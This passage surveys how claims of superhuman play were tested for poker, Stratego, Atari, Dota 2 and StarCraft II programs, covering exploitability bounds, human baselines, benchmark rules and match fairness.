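Two-player no-limit hold'em is far too large for anyone to compute a best response. Until 2016, researchers judged no-limit programs mostly by playing them against each other, and the top programs were very closely matched. In that year's main computer competition, the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, lost to the winner by about 12 and 17 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

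*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a way to compute a lower bound on a program's exploitability that takes little computation. The method, called *local best response*, uses the probability that the program would take each action with each possible hand. From these probabilities and the program's play so far, it calculates how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. It then takes the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again for the rest of the hand.

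Suppose there are 10 big blinds in the pot, and the attacker, who has a 30% chance of winning, can either check or bet another 10. Checking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the program would fold 60% of its possible hands to the bet, and the attacker would beat 20% of the rest, betting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 10) = 4.4$$

so the attacker bets. The real game goes on after this, so the estimate is crude. But the attacker plays by the rules, so a true best response must win at least as much as it does.

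Local best response, a technique for exploiting a poker program's weaknesses, won more than three big blinds per hand from every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. The winning program was not tested because its makers could not take part before the paper's deadline.

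The programs were so weak because they played an approximate equilibrium of a simplified game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. Rival programs with the same weaknesses did not exploit them. Similarly, earlier limit hold'em programs lost little to Cepheus in matches even when they were highly exploitable.

A good result on the test proves much less than a bad one. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. When the attacker could use only those actions, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a true best response would have won 90. When the attacker could use more bet sizes, it won 2,403.

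### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

Within about two months, two programs had beaten professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. A third program, from the makers of the second, moved on to six players:

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Winnings per hand (thousandths of a big blind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (late 2016) | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus (January 2017) | 4 leading specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 |
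| Pluribus (2019) | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 |

Professionals consider 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand a sizeable margin in the two-player game. To test DeepStack, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) recruited opponents through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands. Only 11 finished. After the team subtracted the estimated effect of lucky cards, DeepStack beat ten of the eleven by a statistically significant margin. The adjustment matters even over 3,000 hands. Martin Sturc finished 515 thousandths per hand ahead, but after the adjustment he was 70 behind.

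DeepStack does not work out a complete strategy in advance. Each time it has to act, it runs regret minimisation on the current situation and uses a neural network to estimate what happens beyond the next few actions. Moravčík and colleagues proved that the exploitability of this method stays below

$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the network's estimates, $T$ is the number of rounds of regret minimisation, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. Better estimates and more computing would therefore bring it as close to an equilibrium as one likes. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, which breaks the guarantee. The local best response found no weakness, and in fact lost more than 350 thousandths per hand to it. Moravčík and colleagues concluded that any flaws would take a more sophisticated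 search to find, and did not claim that there were none.

The paper's title uses the term "expert-level", which fits the result. The players were professionals only by their own description, and most had no realistic chance of winning one of the three cash prizes. Overall, they lost about two-thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand, so many must have played badly.

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, won by less but faced much stronger opponents. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) report its match against four top specialists in this form of the game. It beat each of them, and a player no better than they were would have had almost no chance of doing so well overall. That supports calling it superhuman at two-player no-limit hold'em. But according to *CMU Group Describes "Superhuman" Poker AI in Science* (2017), an announcement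 by PSC, the computing centre that ran it, Libratus fixed potential weaknesses during the competition based on how its opponents played. Human players also adjust during a match, so this was fair, but it gave the specialists less chance to find a lasting weakness than Wang's adversary had against a version of KataGo that did not change.

Pluribus played six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it from losing on average. A simpler game shows why. Three players each choose heads or tails, and whoever differs from the other two pays each of them one point. If everyone chooses at random, they break even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players always choose heads, a third who keeps choosing at random is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point per round. This happens even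 if the other two are unskilled and don't know what each other is doing.

For this reason, the case for Pluribus rests on its match results. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, call it "stronger than top human professionals" at six-player no-limit hold'em. In the first experiment, it played 13 professionals who had each won at least a million dollars at poker. It won by 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 even after an adjustment for luck. A program only as good as its opponents would do at least that well about one time in 36. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 with a standard error of 15. The two results are good evidence that Pluribus was better than these players, but much weaker than the evidence for Libratus in the two-player game.

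By 2026 researchers were treating superhuman play at no-limit hold'em as already achieved. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), for example, describe it that way when introducing a program for a version of chess in which players cannot see the whole board. That does not mean the game has been solved. Nobody appears to have calculated the exploitability of any program for the full no-limit game, or come close to the guarantee that Cepheus has for limit hold'em.

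### DeepNash and the online ranking

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and try to capture the opponent's flag. A player learns the rank of an enemy piece only when it fights. Programs like DeepStack have to keep track of every hand a poker opponent might hold. There are 1,326 such hands in hold'em, but a Stratego opponent can have more than 10³³ arrangements, which is too many to track.

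DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by self-play over about 5.5 billion games and did not search during play. Its researchers called their 2022 paper in *Science* "Mastering the Game of Stratego", and DeepMind (2022) also wrote of "mastering Stratego" in its announcement. The main evidence from play against humans was that DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and ranked among the site's top three players.

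Press coverage made stronger claims. Gizmodo's *DeepMind’s New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in ‘Stratego’* reported an 84% win rate "against top human players", and TU Delft's *Why do we care about Stratego?* (2022) said that AI now played better than the best humans.

Those opponents were probably not top players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most serious players had left Gravon by then, and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and attack it repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they had an interest in making this point, but DeepNash's later record supports them. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration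 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. That is impressive for a program, but it isn't mastery in the sense of being better than the best humans.

### How Ataraxos beat the champion

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford developed the rival program, Ataraxos, and published their work in *Nature* in autumn 2026. Like DeepNash, it learned by self-play. Sokota and colleagues kept training stable by making the program play very randomly and change quickly at first, then gradually reducing both the randomness and the speed of change. Training took about 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. The researchers estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost at least $3 million at 2025 prices.

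Ataraxos also looks ahead during play, which DeepNash did not. A second network, the *belief network*, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have behaved. It learned to do this from self-play games, which record the true identity of every piece. A piece that has never moved, for example, may well be a bomb or the flag, which cannot move. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to draw plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. If it has 25 legal moves, it draws about 40 arrangements and tries every move in each. It plays each line forward for 40 moves in all, choosing for both sides, then estimates who is winning and averages the results for each move.

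Ataraxos raises the probability of the better moves somewhat and then chooses at random, because a player that always picked the move with the best average would be predictable and give away its hidden pieces. When Sokota and colleagues removed the limit on how far the search could move away from the network's original choices, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it had with no search. Their explanation is that the search was exploiting habits of Ataraxos's own network, which it uses to predict the opponent, and that real opponents do not share those habits.

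Ataraxos faced a much tougher human test than DeepNash did. Its opponent, Pim Niemeijer, has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. He played 20 games over three weeks, for $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The team told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could prepare between games and reuse anything that worked. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and a co-author of the DeepNash paper, considered this a large handicap for the program.

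Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, lost one and drew four. If wins and losses were equally likely, a player would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about one time in 3,900. The games were not independent, since Niemeijer was learning during the match, but any learning should have helped him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

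Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, it beat Niemeijer 26 wins to 21 over 50 games. With search, it beat him 31 to 14, after he had used those 50 games to study its style.

Ataraxos can therefore be called superhuman, as DeepNash could not, under ordinary tournament conditions and against an opponent who was trying to find its weaknesses. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) overstated the achievement with a headline saying that AI had beaten a human at Stratego for the first time, although DeepNash had already done so.

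### What nobody has measured

Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. The indirect evidence strongly favours Ataraxos, since Niemeijer beat DeepNash in 2023 and lost heavily to Ataraxos. But results against one shared opponent cannot show how large the gap is.

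Nobody appears to have measured Ataraxos's exploitability either. The local best response has to consider every hand an opponent could hold, which is feasible with poker's 1,326 hands but not with Stratego's 10³³ setups. Niemeijer's 20 games were a real attempt to find a weakness, but professionals had used KataGo for years without finding the ring. Training an adversary against a frozen copy of Ataraxos, as Wang's team did with KataGo, would be a more informative test. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, and an adversary might well be cheap to train, since Ataraxos itself cost so little.

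## Which human does "superhuman" at Atari refer to?

The claim that Ataraxos is superhuman at Stratego is based on its play against a four-time world champion who was trying to beat it. Claims that AI is superhuman at Atari video games are usually based on a comparison with the scores of one games tester, which DeepMind published in 2015.

The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console launched in the 1970s. Researchers run them in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that shows a program the screen, takes its joystick commands and reports the score. Most papers test on the same 57 games. DQN, the program in DeepMind's 2015 paper, learned from the screen images, with the same network design and settings for every game. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) calls DQN the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large number of the games.

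Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while scores in some other games pass a million. To compare them, researchers convert each one to a *human-normalised score*:

$$\frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random score}} \times 100\%$$

The random score, which a program gets by choosing its actions at random, counts as 0%, and the tester's score counts as 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the tester's scores and describes them as a professional's. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the baseline as a human given two hours of gameplay. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the same scores a beginner baseline. The tester can be both a professional and a beginner, because someone who tests games for a living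 may still be new to a particular game.

### One Breakout score, three percentages

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Rainbow-IQN, a program that Toromanoff and colleagues built from improved versions of DQN, averaged 175.47 points. Against the tester, that is (175.47 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5), or 600%. Other reference scores give very different results:

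| Human reference | Random score | Human score | Rainbow-IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's tester | 1.5 | 30.5 | 600% |
| "Average human" in *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) | 1.6 | 27.9 | 661% |
| World record | 1.5 | 864 | 20% |

So the same program is six times as good as a human, or a fifth as good, depending on the human.

The score for random play can matter as much as the human score. At Video Pinball, the tester scored 17,668, barely more than the 15,721 that Toromanoff and colleagues measured for random play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists the random score as 0. Rainbow, an earlier program, scored 533,937, which is about 3,000% with Fan's figure and about 26,600% with Toromanoff's. One game like this can dominate an average over 57 games.

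### The tester and the record holders

Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 games from the website Twin Galaxies. On the usual scale, where the tester is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%, while Rainbow's median was about 200%. The size of the gap between the tester and the record varies enormously:

| Game | Tester | World record | Tester as a share of the record (random play = 0%) |
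|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −4,337 | −3,272 | 92% |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21 | 85% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 101,800 | 68% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 864 | 3.4% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 1,219,200 | 0.4% |
| Video Pinball | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 0.002% |

Beating the tester at Skiing therefore takes nearly perfect play, while at Video Pinball it takes almost nothing.

Rainbow-IQN had a median score of 3.1% measured against the records, after 200 million frames of training (about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second). It beat the record in four games, and in three of them, Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender, it was still playing and scoring after 100 hours.

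Part of the problem was that these programs' training counted every reward as at most 1 point, so a big reward was worth no more than a small one. In Bowling, Rainbow-IQN learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.

A world record is a harsh standard, though, because it is one person's best game, while Rainbow-IQN's scores are averages over 100 games in a row. Record holders would not match their own records on average either. Toromanoff and colleagues also had to estimate some records, because the site listed a time or a distance instead of a score. The average score of a strong player would be a fairer comparison, but none of these papers report one.

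### Agent57 and the last six games

By 2020 the best programs beat the tester by a wide margin on most games and learned almost nothing on a few. MuZero, another DeepMind program, scored 27,469% at Beam Rider and did no better than random play at Venture. Its mean over the 57 games was 5,662%, but it beat the tester in only 51.

Some of the hard games give almost no points early on. A player of Montezuma's Revenge may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, so a program that learns only from its score has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates and loses five seconds for each one missed, but the game reports the penalty only at the end. The program then has to work out which much earlier turn was the mistake.

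DeepMind's Agent57 dealt with both problems by learning 32 strategies at once. Some earn extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and others concentrate on the game's score. They also differ in how much weight they give to distant rewards. A selector tracks which strategies have been scoring best and uses those more often. In Skiing, it soon settled on strategies that give distant rewards a lot of weight.

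Unlike earlier agents, Agent57 outscored the tester on all 57 games, although its mean human-normalized score of 4,766% was lower than MuZero's. It passed the tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but most of the other six took much longer, and Skiing took 78 billion.

Fan writes that Agent57 claimed superhuman performance. The paper's abstract claims only that the program "outperforms the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games", which is accurate. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also acknowledged that the benchmark may underestimate what humans can do, and that every program was far from optimal in some games. They did flatter their results by reporting Agent57's highest average score during training instead of its final one.

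### Should records and learning speed count?

Fan argued that a superhuman program should beat the world records and also learn as fast as people do. Agent57 used roughly 100 billion frames, which he calculated to be 52.7 years of continuous play. At the same frame rate, it needed 41 years of play to pass the tester at Skiing. Fan proposed limiting training to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play.

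Learning speed is worth measuring, since a robot cannot practise for 41 years, but it is separate from how well the finished program plays. AlphaZero trained on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, and it still plays chess better than people do.

The argument for requiring programs to beat world records is stronger, because "superhuman" ought to mean better than the best humans. In 2021, Fan counted at least 35 of the 57 records that the leading programs had not broken. Averages hide this. Agent57's scores averaged 126% of the world record, although it had beaten the record in fewer than half the games.

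*GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) reported that its program, which had the most records at the time, had "surpassed 22 human world records" in 200 million frames. But the paper counts a tie as a broken record, and four of the 22 scores (Boxing, Breakout, Chopper Command and Pong) only tie the records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected. In some games a program can't do better than tie, because the best humans have already reached the maximum score, which in Pong is 21.

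### How the rules of the test change the score

The emulator normally produces the same game from the same commands, so a program can score well by memorising one long sequence of commands without reacting to the screen. In 2018 Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions* to prevent this. With a set probability, usually 25%, the emulator repeats the program's previous action instead of the new one. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, this badly hurt the performance of a program that relied on memorised sequences but not that of DQN.

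Machado's group also recommended withholding two kinds of help that many programs had received. One was treating each lost life as the end of a game during training, which taught programs to avoid dying. The other was limiting programs to the commands that did something in a particular game, sometimes just four of the joystick's 18. The group also wanted papers to report average scores during training instead of the best version's score.

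When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under these rules, its median score fell from 4.20% of the world record to 2.61%. That drop was nearly as large as the difference between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules. A new program could therefore look like a substantial advance just because its makers tested it under easier rules.

Time limits also affect scores. In Atlantis and Enduro, a good program never dies, so a 30-minute limit allows about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Rainbow-IQN beat no world records with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit, and four with no limit.

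Toromanoff and colleagues want no time limit on games, because people set the records over several hours. To deal with stuck games, they end any game in which the program goes five minutes without a reward. Fan prefers a 30-minute limit, because a program can loop forever in games such as Kangaroo. The five-minute rule would not always catch this, since Rainbow-IQN found loops that kept earning points. In Bank Heist, it kept collecting the same bonus until time ran out. But a 30-minute limit is unfair to the program when its score is compared with a record that took hours.

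Researchers still test AI on Atari under different rules. *AtariBench* (2026), a test for AI models that process images and text, turns sticky actions off and pauses the game while the model computes its next action.

### Was Montezuma's Revenge solved in 2018?

Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known hard case. Just reaching the key in the first room takes about 70 actions, and mistakes are often fatal. Rainbow scored 384 points, while the human tester scored 4,753.

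In 2018 researchers at Uber announced a method under the title "Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore". Go-Explore keeps a list of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there, so it does not have to survive the whole route each time. Once it has found a high-scoring route, it trains a network to imitate that route reliably.

Going back is easy in an emulator without randomness, because a program can restore a saved state or repeat the commands that led there. Critics objected that this exploited a feature of the test. A person learning the game on a console can't rewind it, and with sticky actions the same commands no longer lead to the same place. Uber's team replied that there should be separate benchmarks with and without randomness in training. Toromanoff and colleagues thought programs should train and play under the same conditions, and in 2019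 they still described the game as unsolved by general algorithms. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) also objected that Go-Explore recognises situations by shrinking the screen image in a way that is "highly specific to Atari".

These objections are about how Go-Explore learned. They are good reasons not to call it a general learning method, but they do not show that the trained network played badly. Whether it played well depends on its scores with randomness switched on and on which human we compare it with.

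Agent57 later beat the tester's score on Montezuma's Revenge with the same settings it used for the other 56 games. Kapturowski and colleagues then built MEME from Agent57. MEME also beat the tester's score, with far less training, and they report similar results with sticky actions. These results show that a general method can learn the game. But the tester's score is 0.4% of the world record, so beating it is far from solving the game in any sense.

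### How much play do the best programs need?

MEME passed the tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, a 200th of what Agent57 needed. It learned from each frame more thoroughly, for example by using it to train all its strategies instead of only the one that was playing. The highest published count of world records appears to be 24, which Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, reported for their program LBC after a billion frames. The table converts frames into hours, days or years of continuous play per game:

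| Program | Play per game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TWISTER (2025) | 1.9 hours | Median of 77% of the tester's score on 26 games |
| GDI (2021) | 39 days | 22 world records beaten or tied |
| MEME (2022) | 75 days | Tester beaten on all 57 games |
| LBC (2023) | 193 days | 24 world records |
| Agent57 (2020) | 41 years | Tester beaten on all 57 games |

*Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) introduces TWISTER and tests it on Atari 100k. This benchmark allows 400,000 frames on each of 26 games, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). That is close to the human tester's two hours of practice, so the benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison of learning speed.

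TWISTER's median score was 77%, so the tester beat it on at least half the games, even though its mean was 162%. The program in *Simulus* (2025) was also uneven. After the same amount of play, it scored 148.9 at Breakout, about five times the tester's score, and 687 at Alien, less than a tenth of the tester's. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a short test encourages researchers to focus on games where the first points are easy to find.

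On the hardest games, programs that learn from a single copy of the game still lose to the human tester. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested a program called Wayfarer on ten of these games, with sticky actions and 200 million frames. Wayfarer learns skills, such as climbing down a ladder or crossing a room, that carry it to distant parts of a game, and it can then choose a whole skill as if it were one action. In Private Eye, a detective must make about 600 correct decisions in a row to reach a gun, and one of Wayfarer's skills reached it after 6% of the training.

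Even so, Wayfarer's median over the ten games was 69% of the tester's score, and its mean was 54%. That matched the best earlier program in the comparison, DreamerV3, which learns from several copies of a game at once. The tester did at least as well as every program on five of the ten games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing. Lintunen and Machado write that all the programs struggled and that there is a lot of room for improvement. This seems inconsistent with the word "mastering" in their title.

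None of the programs compared scored above zero at Pitfall!, a jungle game in which random play loses points. A program that has learned to do nothing scores zero, which counts as 3.4% of human performance because the scale sets random play at 0%.

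## Were StarCraft II and Dota 2 mastered?

In 2018 and 2019, two programs played the best players directly, so nobody had to pick a human baseline. OpenAI Five, built by OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals at StarCraft II. Both games run in real time and hide most of the map, which makes a fair match harder to arrange than in chess or Go. A program can react faster than a person, give more commands and take in more of the game at once, so it may win without making better decisions.

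### The version of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and earns gold to buy items. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along three paths, or lanes. A game takes about 45 minutes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes a program made of five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. It learned by self-play over ten months, playing a fifth of its games against older versions so that it would not forget how to beat earlier strategies. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play.

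OpenAI Five did not play the full game:

- Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.
- Nobody could use certain items that let one player control several units at once.
- Hand-written rules decided which items OpenAI Five bought, which abilities it improved and how it used the courier, a unit that delivers items.

The program also got its information directly from the game instead of from a screen. Several times a second, each copy received about 16,000 values, such as the health and position of every visible unit. A person can find nearly all of this too, but only by moving around the map and clicking on things. Berner and colleagues did not believe that this seriously distorted the comparison with humans, but the matches could not test that because the program had the same view in all of them.

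OpenAI Five's reactions were less of a problem. It responded to a new event after 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple laboratory test. People are probably slower than that during a real game, according to the paper. The program was therefore somewhat faster, but not by enough to decide a game on its own. Its larger advantage was probably that all five copies noticed everything in view at every moment.

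The small set of heroes also helped OpenAI Five before play began. Teams take turns choosing heroes, and 17 heroes allow 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning with every pair in advance, then at each turn chose the hero that gave it the best chance against the strongest replies. With 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, far too many to list in a table. In a blog post the day after the match, Irpan (2019) was sure a learned method could replace the table but counted this as one more hurdle.

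### From five defeats to the world champions

OpenAI Five lost to strong players in August 2018, then won all twelve of its listed games against professional teams from October onwards:

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four of them former or current professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0 | 2 |
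| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

The program's one loss on 5 August came after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it, according to OpenAI (2018). The later losses cannot be explained that way. The two defeats at the end of August took place at The International, the game's world championship.

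OpenAI credited the turnaround to eight times as much training. The version that played OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost in August, although the older one was at a disadvantage because the game's rules had changed since it trained.

Two wins over OG are weak evidence on their own, since an equal team would win both games a quarter of the time. The twelve straight wins against professional teams are much stronger evidence, because an equal team would win all twelve only about one time in 4,000. It is reasonable to say that by April 2019 OpenAI Five was better than the best human teams at the 17-hero game, as long as those teams played more or less normally.

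Berner and colleagues claim more than this. Their abstract concludes from the win over OG that self-play can achieve "superhuman performance on a difficult task", and elsewhere they write of "solving this complex environment". They describe the limits, including the missing heroes, only in the body of the paper. The program was also far from perfect play, even in the restricted version of the game it was trained on. After the OG match, the team trained a second program from scratch in two months, using the final settings, and it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

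### The public finds a weakness

Irpan also predicted that someone would find a strange strategy that the program handled badly. OpenAI had already learned that clever tricks could beat an earlier program, which played one hero against one, and it wanted to know whether OpenAI Five had similar weaknesses. From 18 to 21 April 2019, it let anyone play against OpenAI Five online in an event called OpenAI Five Arena.

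The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them before play had started. Without the abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The difference is small, but reports mixed the two sets of figures. GamesBeat gave 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which includes the abandoned games.

Several reports also confused counts of games with counts of people. Berner and colleagues write in one place that the program beat "99.4% of human players", and DeepMind's AlphaStar paper repeats a similar figure. In fact, 29 of 3,193 teams won at least one game, so 99.1% of teams never did. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot* is about right if "players" means "teams". WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* overstates the number of winning teams as 42,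 which is the number of games the program lost.

ONE Esports reported that one team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all the human wins. Its players avoided fighting OpenAI Five's heroes and spread out along the lanes to attack buildings. They also killed the program's creeps far from their own base, which made the base hard to destroy because buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are near. The players used invisibility, which the program had not learned to deal with, to escape and to slip past it. The program was slow to defend its own main building, and the team had bought items that destroy buildings quickly.

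This resembles what happened to KataGo, but the Dota 2 weakness was easier to find. People found it within four days, without training an adversary.

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, thought more training could fix some of this, including the trouble with invisibility. But he called the hand-written rules "a clear weakness that won't change with training". Berner and colleagues say they saw no reason to replace those rules because the program was already superhuman. The arena results suggest the rules were worth replacing, at least if the aim was a program that people could not beat reliably.

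### AlphaStar's ten wins and one defeat

In StarCraft II, two players each gather resources, build a base and raise an army that can reach hundreds of units. They see only the parts of the map near their own forces. Each plays one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and strategies. Fast players have an advantage because a player who directs each unit separately in a battle can beat a larger army.

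AlphaStar began by imitating human games. DeepMind then trained it in a "league", in which hundreds of versions played each other and new versions learned to beat the old ones. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and then Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019.

DeepMind's 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, is subtitled "Mastering the real-time strategy game StarCraft II" and says the matches took place "without any game restrictions". It also explains that AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. TLO normally plays Zerg, so he was not using the race he knew best. DeepMind ranked MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players, which makes his 5–0 defeat a much more impressive result. Both professionals faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so they had little chance to learn one opponent's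 habits.

The conditions changed a great deal during 2019:

| | December 2018 | January 2019 | Summer 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | MaNa | Players on the European server |
| What the program saw | Everything in view of its units, across the map | Roughly one screen at a time | Roughly one screen at a time |
| Races | Protoss | Protoss | All three |
| Maps | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| League training | Up to 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |
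| Result | Won 10, lost 0 | Won 0, lost 1 | Won 61 of 90 |

The January game was a live exhibition on the day of the announcement. AlphaStar now had to move a camera around the map as a person does, and MaNa won. Some reports added this loss to the results of the earlier matches. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reported in its headline that professionals "Went One for 11", which treats two quite different versions of AlphaStar as one player.

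Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, gives three possible reasons for AlphaStar's later loss to MaNa. The program may have struggled with the camera. It may have needed more training, since versions with about as much training had lost 94% of their games to those that beat MaNa in December. Or it may have had obvious flaws all along, and MaNa needed six games to find one. He made small attacks on the program's base, and it kept responding badly. Korzekwa thought the first two reasons mattered more but could not rule out the third.

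### Did AlphaStar win because it was faster?

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which makes the program look slow. Five days later, DeepMind explained in an added note that keys that repeat a command rapidly had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

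The dispute is mainly about those bursts. Korzekwa, who works on AI forecasting, went through the recorded games and found that in the second game against MaNa, both players' fastest five seconds looked similar, at 495 actions per minute for AlphaStar and 615 for MaNa. But MaNa peaked early in the game, by switching back and forth between two groups without giving them any orders, while AlphaStar peaked in the middle of a battle, when every action mattered.

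Korzekwa then checked 15 games between fast professionals. In combat they usually peaked at between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he could not confirm that anyone went above about 450. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar had at least one five-second burst at nearly 500 or more, which is about 42 precise commands with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concluded that the difference was large enough to have substantially influenced the result.

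His evidence is limited because he had to judge by eye which moments counted as combat and, by his own account, is no expert at the game. But DeepMind's averages don't contradict him, because an average over a whole game gives little information about the few seconds that decide it.

*Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* (Madan, 2020) describes how this speed let AlphaStar attack with a large group of Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance, and pull each one to the back just before it died. Human players know this technique but cannot carry it out as precisely.

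DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through speed or its view of the map. As evidence, it reported that a version using the camera became almost as strong as the one without it, with a rating above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale. But that rating came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, and the same scale placed both versions well above MaNa, who had just beaten one of them. The comparison also did not test whether speed mattered, because the camera version could still act in fast bursts.

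### What the Nature paper claimed

DeepMind responded to the complaints by changing the test. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2019) describes a version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera and could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It took about a tenth of a second to act on what it saw, and on average it looked at the game only about once every 0.37 seconds.

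TLO, by then a co-author of the paper, wrote that the new version felt "very fair" and that its control was not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. Korzekwa's review of the first public games supports this. The fastest bursts he saw were about 380 actions per minute, outside combat. Vinyals and colleagues found that raising the speed limit in a smaller training experiment made the program weaker. They suggest the faster program had focused on perfecting small battles instead of learning a variety of strategies.

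Madan thought even these rules favoured the program. AlphaStar could click on a unit when only a few of its pixels were on the screen, and unlike people, it wasted no actions. He proposed comparing programs with people who can slow a game down and time every command exactly. This would come closer to testing planning alone, although in a two-player game both sides would have to play at the slower speed.

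The new AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against European players who had agreed to possibly face it. It reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of ranked players.
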